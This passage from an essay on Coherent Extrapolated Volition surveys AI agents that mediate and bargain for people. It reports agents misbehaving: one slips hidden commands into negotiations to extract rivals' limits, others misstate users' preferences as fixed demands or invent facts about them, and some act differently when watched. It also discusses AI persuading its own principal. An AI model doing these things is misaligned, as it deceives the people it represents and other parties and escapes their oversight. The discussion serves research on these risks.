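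It is less clear how to tell whom a preference is about. Suppose Mara wants Otto to stop creating servants who suffer. Her wish is about Otto, who doesn't approve of it. It is also about the servants, who would approve if asked, but the rule covers only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. The AI might therefore ignore Mara's wish and let Otto carry on. A fanatic could also claim that he wants to punish Steve out of concern for Steve's well-being, because punishment will save Steve's soul. The rule also doesn't help the two worshippers, because their quarrel is about stones.

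Cederborg admits that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people this kind of influence. He considers such influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Requiring it is most useful for rejecting designs that clearly don't provide it.

Cederborg thinks that this includes every AI whose goal is to do what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer does. They all care equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no principle against changing someone in this way. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him a say over preferences about himself will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can do both, and that CEV wrongly does what the group wants instead of giving people this say.

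Other ways of combining preferences can also give some people dangerous amounts of power. Suppose an AI rescales everyone's utilities to have the same spread and then adds them up, a method Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred for moral theories. One man wants exactly one of a million possible outcomes and thinks all the others are equally bad. Because his utilities hardly vary, rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about 1,000. Someone who likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2, so the man can outvote nearly 500 such people. With 10²¹ outcomes, he could outvote everyone alive, whatever he wanted.

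These examples support Cederborg's claim that a procedure can sound fair and still leave individuals unprotected. Cederborg also argues that if Steve has no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, he has no reason to expect it to help him rather than hurt him. This doesn't follow, because a baby has no influence over what its parents want for it, and most parents want it to do well. If most people, after reflection, wished strangers well, Steve would have some reason for optimism under many procedures. He wouldn't have a guarantee, though, and he might reasonably insist on one when dealing with a superintelligence.

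Giving every principal a separate AI doesn't provide that guarantee either. Ben's AI would adopt Ben's preferences about Ana, including hostile ones. Ana's AI could try to defend her, but how well she fared would depend on its power.

### A majority that agrees to do harm

The dangers so far have come from a few people with too much power. Arbital also considers a danger from the majority, which it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would be happy to create and hurt artificial people as long as the 90% kept their own rights. The other 10% are horrified, and they include the people who paid for the AI, built it or chose not to oppose it.

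By assumption, the usual reasons for counting everyone equally no longer persuade that 10%. Treating the majority fairly would wrong the artificial people. The project isn't betraying its supporters, because the 90% never supported it. The minority can't treat the result as the product of a wiser process, since they would still reject it after full reflection. They also can't win the issue by trading votes, because the others gain too much from having victims.

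A better baseline would not solve this, because it protects only the parties to the bargain. The artificial people don't exist yet, so they have no delegates and nothing to offer. Cederborg's rule also leaves them unprotected unless the builders extend it to beings the AI might create.

Arbital's answer is the three-stage check, in which the project's contributors can refuse twice before the AI shuts down or follows an agreed fallback. Arbital adds two restrictions to stop the contributors from using the check to bargain. First, the AI extrapolates people without any worry about the check, since they might otherwise change what they ask for to please the contributors. Second, it removes strategic reasons from the contributors' extrapolated selves, so they may vote "no" only if the result is too horrible to allow, not because they expect to like the next stage better.

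Arbital defends the second stage, which leaves out the parts of people that would disregard others, as a kind of poetic justice. If it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the contributors may disregard those parts in turn. That is a good reply to someone who would ignore everybody else. It works less well against the selfish majority, who may respect all human beings and deny only that artificial people count. The second stage would leave out this part of them only if "others" includes artificial people, which they dispute.

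The check breaks equal standing. Someone in a tribe that has never heard of AI might gain enormously from everyone's CEV, and other people could stop it without giving her a vote. Because votes depend on contribution, a single investor who supplied most of the money might decide the result. Arbital replies that the contributors' power should not be turned against them, and that fairness doesn't require them to run something they would regret having built. This justifies letting contributors refuse, but the arrangement is still unequal.

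How much harm this inequality does depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the contributors were the al-Qaeda programmers of Yudkowsky's 2004 test. They might reject a CEV that let unbelievers live in peace, and then reject the second version too. If the AI then shuts down, they have denied everyone else its benefits but have not gained the power to rule them. That outcome is much better than giving them extra votes on what the AI does.

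But the contributors would still have their laboratory. The AI can remove strategic reasons from its models of them, but the real contributors would know that two refusals put them back in charge. They could then build an AI that served only themselves. The check would therefore be safer if the agreed fallback removed the project from their control.

With several AIs, the contributors to each project could demand a similar check on any joint settlement. Each group could then block an agreement, as Otto blocked the collective procedure. People who had contributed to no project would have no vote on whether to refuse the agreement.

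## Can today's AI systems negotiate for people?

The AI representatives in the examples so far have known what their principals want and have bargained for it faithfully. Language models can already do parts of this job, and researchers have begun to test how well. The job combines three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- *Mediating* is finding a statement that the members of a group can all accept.
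- *Bargaining on instructions* is making deals that serve what a principal says they want.
- *Bargaining for a volition* is making deals that serve what a principal would want on reflection.

Thousands of people have tried AI mediators, and AI agents following instructions have bargained in more than 100,000 trial negotiations. None of the experiments described here tests bargaining on behalf of a volition, which a version of CEV with many AIs would need.

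### Simulating a citizens' panel

In March 2023 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, published a plan on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, with the subtitle "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, borrows from deliberative democracy, in which a small group of randomly chosen citizens studies a question, argues about it and decides. Running such a group, known as a mini-public, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An AI company may face millions of questions about values, such as what a chatbot should say to someone who asks about abortion. Leike would therefore imitate mini-publics:

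1. *Collect questions* on which well-informed people disagree because they value different things.
2. *Record people deliberating.* Participants from varied backgrounds discuss the questions, with AI assistants supplying the facts. Each also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. *Train a language model to imitate them.* Given a participant's description, the model learns to argue as that participant did.
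4. *Simulate.* When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different descriptions deliberate, and some rule turns their discussion into an answer.

Leike imagines a button beside each chatbot reply. A user who objected to the reply could press the button to start a simulated mini-public, then read or join its discussion. If the mini-public disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the chatbot's training.

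The result depends heavily on the rule used in the last step. One candidate is quadratic voting, where casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits from a fixed budget, so a minority can put more of its credits into the questions that matter most to it. Real voters would be tempted to trade votes on a black market, but a simulation can forbid this. Bostrom's parliament instead relied on vote trading to protect minorities.

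Leike presents the plan as a concrete step towards CEV because it teaches an AI how people think about questions of value. But the plan represents people's present values, while CEV would need the simulated people to change their views over time. Under Leike's plan, developers wait for real people to change their views and then record new deliberations. He accepts that this limits moral progress to human speed.

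In the longer run, Leike would replace each simulated person with an AI that is much cleverer than the person but closely aligned with them. Aligning AI with a society would then reduce to aligning one AI with each person. The result would be a parliament of AI representatives, and it would face the same difficulty as per-principal extrapolation. Education tends to change people's values, and Leike doesn't know how to make a simulated person a better deliberator without changing that person's values.

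Leike also lists political drawbacks. Most people would never take part, few would understand the technology, and nobody would be to blame for a bad decision. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, because people with unequal power and deep disagreements need fair and transparent procedures to settle their differences. It argues that the models are more promising as a way to improve public discussion. Leike would also keep people in charge of important decisions, and meant the simulation as a cheap approximation for the many small ones. The dispute is then about which decisions count as small, and a company running the simulation would have an interest in how they are classified.

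### Statements that a group can accept

Developers have built mediators that work with real participants. DeepMind made one in 2022, which Leike cites as a first step in this direction. The system drafted consensus statements and ranked them by predicting how much each member of the group would like them. People preferred its best statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests that the statements depended on what each person had written.

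DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a group statement from participants' written opinions on a political question, then revises it in response to their criticisms (Tessler et al., 2024). Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups' views tended to move closer together during the process.

These experiments tested mediation. Participants gave nothing up by endorsing a statement and faced no consequences for refusing. Suppose Ana still wants the valley to stay forest and Ben still wants to farm it. Both might endorse a statement that the valley matters to everyone who lives near it and any decision should respect its wildlife and its farmers. The statement could make them more willing to talk, but it wouldn't settle whether the valley is farmed.

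*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up by the system's developers, examines whether such tools could ease the conflict between wide participation, serious deliberation and political equality. An AI mediator can serve far more groups than human mediators can. Whether it treats a group's members equally depends on how it weighs their predicted reactions, which is again a choice of voting rule.

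### A personal agent for everyone

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes giving each person an AI agent that bargains for them alone, unlike a mediator, which works for the whole group. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by a private deal. Bargaining is usually difficult because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects AI agents to make it so easy that people could negotiate over things that governments now regulate.

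In one of his examples, a delivery truck is about to enter a street where a child has asthma:

1. The family's agent has learned from many conversations how much they mind diesel fumes.
2. It announces a price for driving past, as do the neighbours' agents.
3. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route.
4. If the truck drives through, an automatic system transfers the money, and courts stand behind the contract.

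Suppose 30 households each ask for 10 cents to let a truck drive through, for a total of $3. The truck would take a detour if it cost $2, but would drive through if the detour cost $5. The agents could waive the charge for a neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth.

Krier foresees that somebody might demand an absurd price, as Otto did. He suggests that when a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, the homeowners form a club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating can make the deal fail and doesn't increase anyone's payment.

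This isn't always true. Suppose Ana, Ben and Mara would accept no less than $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 respectively. If all three must agree and receive the same amount, the club has to ask for $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If Mara claims that she needs $50,000, the club asks for $150,000, and a developer who would pay up to $180,000 accepts. Mara gains $20,000 by lying because her claim sets the price. Krier also proposes a regular tax on whatever price people claim, which would make Mara's lie expensive if it lasted long enough. He would also make people who veto a project compensate everyone else who loses because of the veto.

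Making bargaining easy does not settle who has to pay whom. If the truck's owner starts with a right to make fumes, the family has to pay the owner to keep the truck away. Krier treats the choice of starting rights as a constitutional one. He would begin with existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them. He notes that a poor farmer might sell a right to pollute at a low price just because he needs the money, so some negotiations would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

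Krier's agents would mostly follow their principals' instructions when bargaining, though they would infer many of those instructions. People often demand far more to give up something than they would have paid to get it, and Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct for this or treat it as part of what its principal wants. Correcting for it would be a step towards extrapolated volition, because the agent would be acting for a somewhat idealised principal.

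Like Krier, Obadia (2026) envisages agents that negotiate for people. His programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research agency, describes them as "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to people's preferences as they negotiate. Faithfulness is hard to guarantee when other parties build and run the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that an agent may also serve its developer, a platform or an advertiser, which they call "shadow principals". Krier relies on competition to deal with such agents, expecting people to notice when an agent serves them badly and switch to another.

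### Imagining the agreement instead

Some decisions are too quick or too minor even for automated bargaining. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that a single AI should estimate what the people affected would have agreed to. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would accept under fair conditions. The AI is "resource rational" if it spends only as much effort finding those terms as the decision warrants.

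An AI system can choose to follow a rule that people have already agreed on, consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation between the people affected. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m. but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that only follows rules would enforce the ban, while one that simulates the negotiation can work out that the ban has no purpose that night.

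Levine and colleagues judge an arrangement *x* by the Nash product of people's gains, Δ*u*, with no cooperation as the disagreement point. A method *m* leads to some arrangement *x*ₘ and costs *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) in computing, time and questions to people. The AI picks the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × Δ*u*₂(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

Suppose following a rule yields a product of 6 with a penalty of 1, while simulating a negotiation yields 9 with a penalty of 2. The AI should simulate the negotiation, because 9 − 2 is greater than 6 − 1. If the rule also yielded 9, as it might in a routine case, the AI should follow the rule because its penalty is smaller.

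Unlike the Nash solution, the formula depends on the scale of each person's utilities. If we divide all of Ana's utilities by ten, the products in the first example drop to 0.6 and 0.9 while the costs stay at 1 and 2, so the AI should now follow the rule. The effort it puts in for people therefore depends on arbitrary units. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make the idea precise, and fixing it would require putting gains and costs on a common scale.

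They also tested four language models on 240 cases, after developing their prompts on 130 others. One case was whether an AI agent may open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach him. In the 120 easy cases, the usual rule and a simulated negotiation gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone could benefit only if the AI broke the rule. Models prompted to follow rules did well on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both, but wrote the longest answers. Models prompted to choose a method first were nearly as accurate and wrote less.

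The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, and they built the hard cases so that a simulated negotiation would reach those answers. The results show that a prompt can make a model reason in a particular way, but not that real people would have agreed to the outcomes it imagined. The same model played all the parties and judged what was best for them. Levine and colleagues suggest a design closer to a negotiation, in which separate AIs argue for different people and a human committee accepts or rejects the outcome.

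### A hundred thousand negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament between AI agents that bargained on people's instructions. The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write the instructions. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

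Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. This earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, although they got less out of each deal. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they reached, partly at the other side's expense.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself slipped hidden commands into its messages to make other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, then rejected anything worse. The other agents rated it among the least pleasant to deal with. The best agent overall had instructions to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to guard its plans against such attacks. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for the value it created, the value it claimed and the impression it left.

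Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which was small and cheap even at the time. The tournament therefore compared instructions and did not test what happens when one side has a better model. Hidden commands may work less well on current systems, but they show how a representative can fail a principal whose wishes it understands perfectly. If Ben's AI can make Ana's reveal that she would settle for 3 of 10 units, Ana will probably get 3, whatever bargaining solution they meant to use.

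The points came from the organisers' scenarios, so no agent had to find out what a real person wanted. No one had to live with the result, either.

### A worse representative, and who notices

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

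Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know that the models differed or which run would decide the actual trades. The deciding run used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

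In the mixed runs, participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs, Anthropic estimates that a seller with Opus received $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average item sold for about $20, so these are differences of roughly an eighth. Some were much larger:

| | Opus represents the participant | Haiku represents the participant |
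|---|---|---|
| Price of the same broken bicycle | $65 | $38 |
| Price of the same lab-grown ruby | $65 | $35 |
| Average fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both) | 4.05 | 4.06 |

The last row shows that people rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them, so they did not seem to notice the difference. Anthropic also showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A coin tossed 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

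This is a small experiment with volunteers who know each other and work for the company that made the agents. A $2 loss on a second-hand book is easy to overlook, and people might check a contract for a house more carefully. But the result counts against Krier's hope that competition will weed out poor agents, since people who can't tell that they have a poor agent have no reason to switch. Anthropic also found no significant benefit from telling agents to drive a hard bargain, once it allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked for.

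Krier's partial answer to inequality is to give everyone a basic agent or credits to pay for one, much as courts provide public defenders. He also expects good agents to become cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But bargaining depends on how good an agent is compared with the other side's. When the seller's agent was Opus and the buyer's was Haiku, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when both were Opus. Giving everyone a basic agent would therefore leave a gap as long as richer people could buy better ones. A reader of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site raises a similar worry, that someone with a more powerful agent could trick whatever payment system the others relied on. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also expects results to depend on the agent's capability and the task.

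The participants' agents also made mistakes. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he would presumably have said no if asked. In another negotiation, an agent invented a recent house move for the person it represented. Both agents went beyond what they had learned in a ten-minute interview, as any representative must when it extrapolates, and nobody was there to correct them.

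Having the principal present causes other problems. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares agents negotiating with their user present to agents negotiating alone with the same private information. With a user present, agents made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and their opening offers were generally more aggressive, though less so in one game. They also misrepresented their users more often, turning a flexible preference into a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations, compared with 2.92% when no user was present. One user described a target as strong but not a minimum and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable.

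If both representatives do this, they can miss a deal that both principals want, just as representatives who bluff can. A principal who checks on an agent by watching a few negotiations will not see how it bargains when left alone.

### Changing the principal's mind

A representative that can't get Ana a good deal can still satisfy her by persuading her that the deal it got is what she wanted.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the main design, people in the UK rated how far they agreed with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again.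 A control group chatted about something unrelated.

The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

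| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points, compared with control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

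The arguments in these experiments were about public policy, and changing someone's view of a tax is easier than changing what she cares about most. No participant talked to an AI that was also supposed to represent them. But a personal agent would have much longer than 14 minutes with its principal, and far more information about her than these systems had about strangers.

Suppose Ana wants 7 of 10 units, and her AI predicts that on reflection she would be content with 4. They discuss it, and she comes to agree. The prediction may have come true only because of that discussion, in which case the AI produced the volition it claims to have extrapolated. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive her. If its developers train it on how satisfied people are with their deals, changing Ana's mind earns as much reward as getting her more units, and is often easier.

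An AI's ability to persuade people undermines two checks on extrapolation. One is to predict what people will think after studying the evidence and then see whether they do. A model that also chooses the evidence can make its prediction come true without knowing anything about their volitions. The other is Yudkowsky's idea of short distance, where a person would agree with her extrapolated volition as soon as someone explained it. Her agreement is weaker evidence if whoever explained it could also have talked her into something else.

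Persuasion does not always replace a person's volition with someone else's. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied, and CEV depends on what people would want if they knew more. This kind of influence may sometimes resemble deliberation. In another experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with language models, and their views tended to move in the same direction as those of earlier participants in organised deliberations on the same proposals. But it matters who selects the information and for what purpose, because an AI that argues for one side gives Ana more facts but selects them to favour that side.

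Shadow principals would have good reason to influence that selection. Krier describes a health insurer that offers a discount to customers who let their own agents discourage them from buying sugary food. He sees this as a voluntary deal that prevents a crude tax, and a customer who wants to eat better might welcome it. But the insurer is also paying for an agent to change what its principal wants.

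### Checks on a representative

The best evidence is for slowing the AI down. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply at the speed and length of a human debater, about 51 words after 92 seconds instead of almost 300 words at once, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Ana's representative would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater after eight hours of coaching, so a speed limit would reduce the danger but not remove it. It would also make the agent less useful for explaining a complicated contract.

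Other proposals are meant to expose bad representation. Leike would publish simulated deliberations and rerun them with different participants and voting rules to see whether the answer changes. He would also keep comparing simulated panels with real ones, which is the most expensive test but the closest to what he wants to measure. A similar method would work for bargaining agents. Anthropic discovered the difference between Opus and Haiku only by running the same market several times. An independent inspector could replay a sample of people's negotiations with a better model to see what those people had lost. These inspections would have to happen without waiting for complaints, because the people concerned may never make any.

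The simplest precaution against an AI persuading the person it represents would be to give different jobs to different AIs. One could record what Ana wants before talks begin and another could negotiate, and neither would be asked to change her mind. If she wants to reconsider, two more AIs could argue for different conclusions, in both orders and with equal time. No experiment has tested whether this protects people from their own representatives. But if Ana ends up agreeing with whichever AI spoke last, that would at least show that an AI's account of her volition shouldn't be trusted, and her negotiator should keep to what she asked for at the start.

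## What can go wrong when separately aligned AI systems bargain?

Even if each AI knows its principal's extrapolated volition and bargains for nothing else, two such AIs could still start a war that neither principal wants. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both saw nuclear war as a catastrophe, probably worse than complete surrender, but they came close to fighting one anyway. Torges doubts that superhuman intelligence on both sides would have guaranteed a peaceful outcome. Bargainers have to settle on the same agreement out of many, and rationality alone does not determine which one.

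### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In Torges's example, two parties want the same territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide it, and if the other rejects the offer, they go to war.

Suppose the territory is worth 10 units and a war would leave each side with 1. Ana has farmed part of the land for years, so her AI thinks a fair division gives her 6, and it offers Ben 4. Ben's AI thinks only an equal split is fair and rejects anything below 5. The two sides go to war and end up with 1 each, instead of 6 for Ana and 4 for Ben.

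Ben's AI can have a good reason to refuse 4 even though the alternative, war, is worth only 1. If it accepted anything better than war, Ana's AI could offer it 1.1. A commitment to reject unfair offers protects Ben from this, at the risk of an occasional war. Torges suggests that training might reward such a commitment, that the AI might copy it from people, or that developers might build it in to gain an advantage over rivals.

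The parties might instead fight briefly and then go back to negotiating. Torges replies that this won't work if their weapons are too destructive or their commitments are irrevocable.

People make similar choices over money in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. In a study that Torges cites, the average offer from Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the averages ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone used to offering 25% could easily offend someone from another society. Most studies of games played across cultures find that people cooperate less than they do within their own culture, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

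### Hidden limits

Two AIs with the same idea of fairness can still end up at war if one doesn't know what the other will accept. Suppose Ana's AI knows that Ben's will insist on at least 3 units or at least 5, but not which. Offering 5 is safe and leaves Ana with 5. Offering 3 leaves her with 7 if Ben's AI accepts and 1 if it fights. If the chance that it accepts is *p*, the lower offer is worth

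7*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p*

Offering 3 is worth more than 5 on average whenever *p* is above two-thirds. If Ana's AI puts *p* at 80%, it will make that offer, which is worth 5.8 on average, and accept a one-in-five risk of war. It serves Ana faithfully by taking that risk. Ben's AI could announce that it needs 5, but it would have reason to say the same if it were willing to take 3.

The two AIs may also start with different estimates. Ben's AI might think that Ana's AI puts the chance at only 50%. It would then expect an offer of 5 and make no effort to prove that it is serious. Torges calls this the *prior selection problem*. One side may think its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and no rule of reasoning determines the correct starting estimate. An AI's estimate might depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents it practised against.

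An inspector trusted by both sides could reveal what Ben's AI would accept. But if each AI had already bound itself to its own standard of fairness, the two could still fight even if they knew everything about each other.

### Two standards of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when separately trained AIs have different standards. In its simplest game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. The first player prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, but both get nothing if they go to different concerts.

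| | Both hear Bach | Both hear Stravinsky | They toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second player | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Worse-off player's result | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the most to whoever does worse, and the coin toss is the Nash bargaining solution. All three standards are impartial, since swapping the players' names would not change the ranking of outcomes, so impartiality leaves three reasonable answers here. It does rule out some demands, since no impartial standard would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10.

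Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of AI players with methods designed to produce cooperation, then matched players from different pairs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, players usually cooperated with their new partners too. In games like the concert game, they did slightly worse with new partners who had the same standard and much worse with those who had a different one.

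In one of these games, two players collected coins on a grid. They could take some coins only by acting together, which gave the largest total but benefited one player more. A player concerned about inequality would sometimes let the player who benefited less take a different coin alone. A player concerned only with the total could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

The researchers then made some players flexible. When a flexible player detected that its partner was following another acceptable standard, it picked again from its own list instead of punishing. The table shows the scores of some of the pairs in the coin game, where 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by one of the two standards.

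| | Second player: total only | Second player: inequality too | Second player: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First player: flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible player was enough to raise the score from 0.12 to 0.91. But a flexible player follows whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on, so each principal would like the other's AI to be the flexible one. Stastny and colleagues show a general trade-off: the better a player does against partners with many different standards, the easier it is to exploit.

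These were small neural networks in simple games. They knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers gave them the standards to choose from. Language models could discuss which standard to use. Torges thinks they could agree on one but might not, because each standard favours somebody. Choosing a standard is therefore another bargain, which can fail in the same way.

Torges thinks developers could agree on a standard more easily than their future AIs could, because the developers can't yet tell which standard will favour them. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for agreeing on CEV before anyone knows its outcome. Developers could train their systems against one another before release, or give them a common standard. In a close race, however, each developer might make an irreversible choice before learning what the others had chosen.

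### Demands and threats

An AI can gain an advantage by making the first demand. If Ana's AI irrevocably demands 6 of the 10 units, Ben's AI does best by accepting the other 4, since war would leave Ben with 1. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit quickly.

In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In one of its examples, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately check whether the other has done the same. Both may bind their successors before finding out, and their demands would then add up to 120% of the resource.

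Each system could instead promise to demand 60% unless the other has already made a conflicting commitment. But the other could exploit that exception by committing early to a high demand and waiting for the first to back down. Both may therefore prefer commitments they cannot withdraw.

Threats are dangerous for similar reasons. Unlike the fanatics who gained from the random-dictator baseline, Ben's AI could threaten Ana without wanting to hurt anyone. If her AI would give up 2 units to save a forest, Ben's AI could gain by threatening to burn it down. Ana's AI could commit never to give in, which would make the threat pointless if Ben's AI believed the commitment. But if Ben's AI thought Ana's AI was bluffing and had committed to carrying out the threat, it would burn the forest down.

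### Making failure less costly

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way for principals to limit the damage without agreeing on what is fair. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off however their representatives would have bargained without the change, so the principals don't have to predict how that bargaining would have gone.

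In one example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Their representatives, Alice and Bob, decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country has an army ready, it can invade the other, so both send armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The two parliaments can tell Alice and Bob not to use armies, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were a war. They could enforce this by rewarding each representative according to the middle column of the table, where Aliceland's or Alice's number comes first.

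| | Value to the countries, with armies | Value the representatives use, without armies | Value to the countries, without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so Alice and Bob should make the same demands with or without armies. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the result is unchanged.

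Suppose Alice and Bob each demand the desert a quarter of the time, as they would in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. They clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that neither can lose by the change without knowing how often a clash would happen.

Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. The representatives also have to act as though the harmless clash were terrible. If they used the countries' real values instead, both would always demand the desert, and Aliceland would get only 1 in cases where Bob would otherwise have backed down and left it with 2.

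An AI representative would therefore have to pursue a goal that its principal does not have. This conflicts with the idea of giving each AI only its principal's extrapolated volition, though the principal might well approve of that goal on reflection.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar defence against threats, called a *surrogate goal*. Ana could make her AI care slightly more about a worthless block of concrete than about the forest. Ben's AI would then do better to threaten the block, if destroying it were no harder for Ben than burning the forest. If Ben's AI carried out the threat, Ana would lose nothing she values. This works only if Ben's AI believes that Ana's AI would give up as much to save the block as to save the forest.

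In another version, AIs bargain as they normally would but agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this kind of arrangement *renegotiation*. The AIs keep their original demands, but if these conflict, they switch to a less harmful outcome that both have proposed.

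### Why someone might refuse a safe improvement

Making a breakdown in bargaining less harmful can encourage bargainers to demand more. If Ana's AI would normally ask for 5 units but asks for 6 because a breakdown would now be harmless, Ben's AI has a reason to reject the arrangement that made it harmless. Ana's AI would have to show that its demands had not changed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two definitions of this. Under the first, Ana's AI makes the same demands as it would if Ben's AI had refused to take part. Under the second, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that Ben's AI would refuse. An AI that expects most others to take part might demand 60% from everyone, including those who refuse, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known about a refusal in advance. That AI meets the first definition but not the second, and researchers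 disagree about whether meeting the second is necessary.

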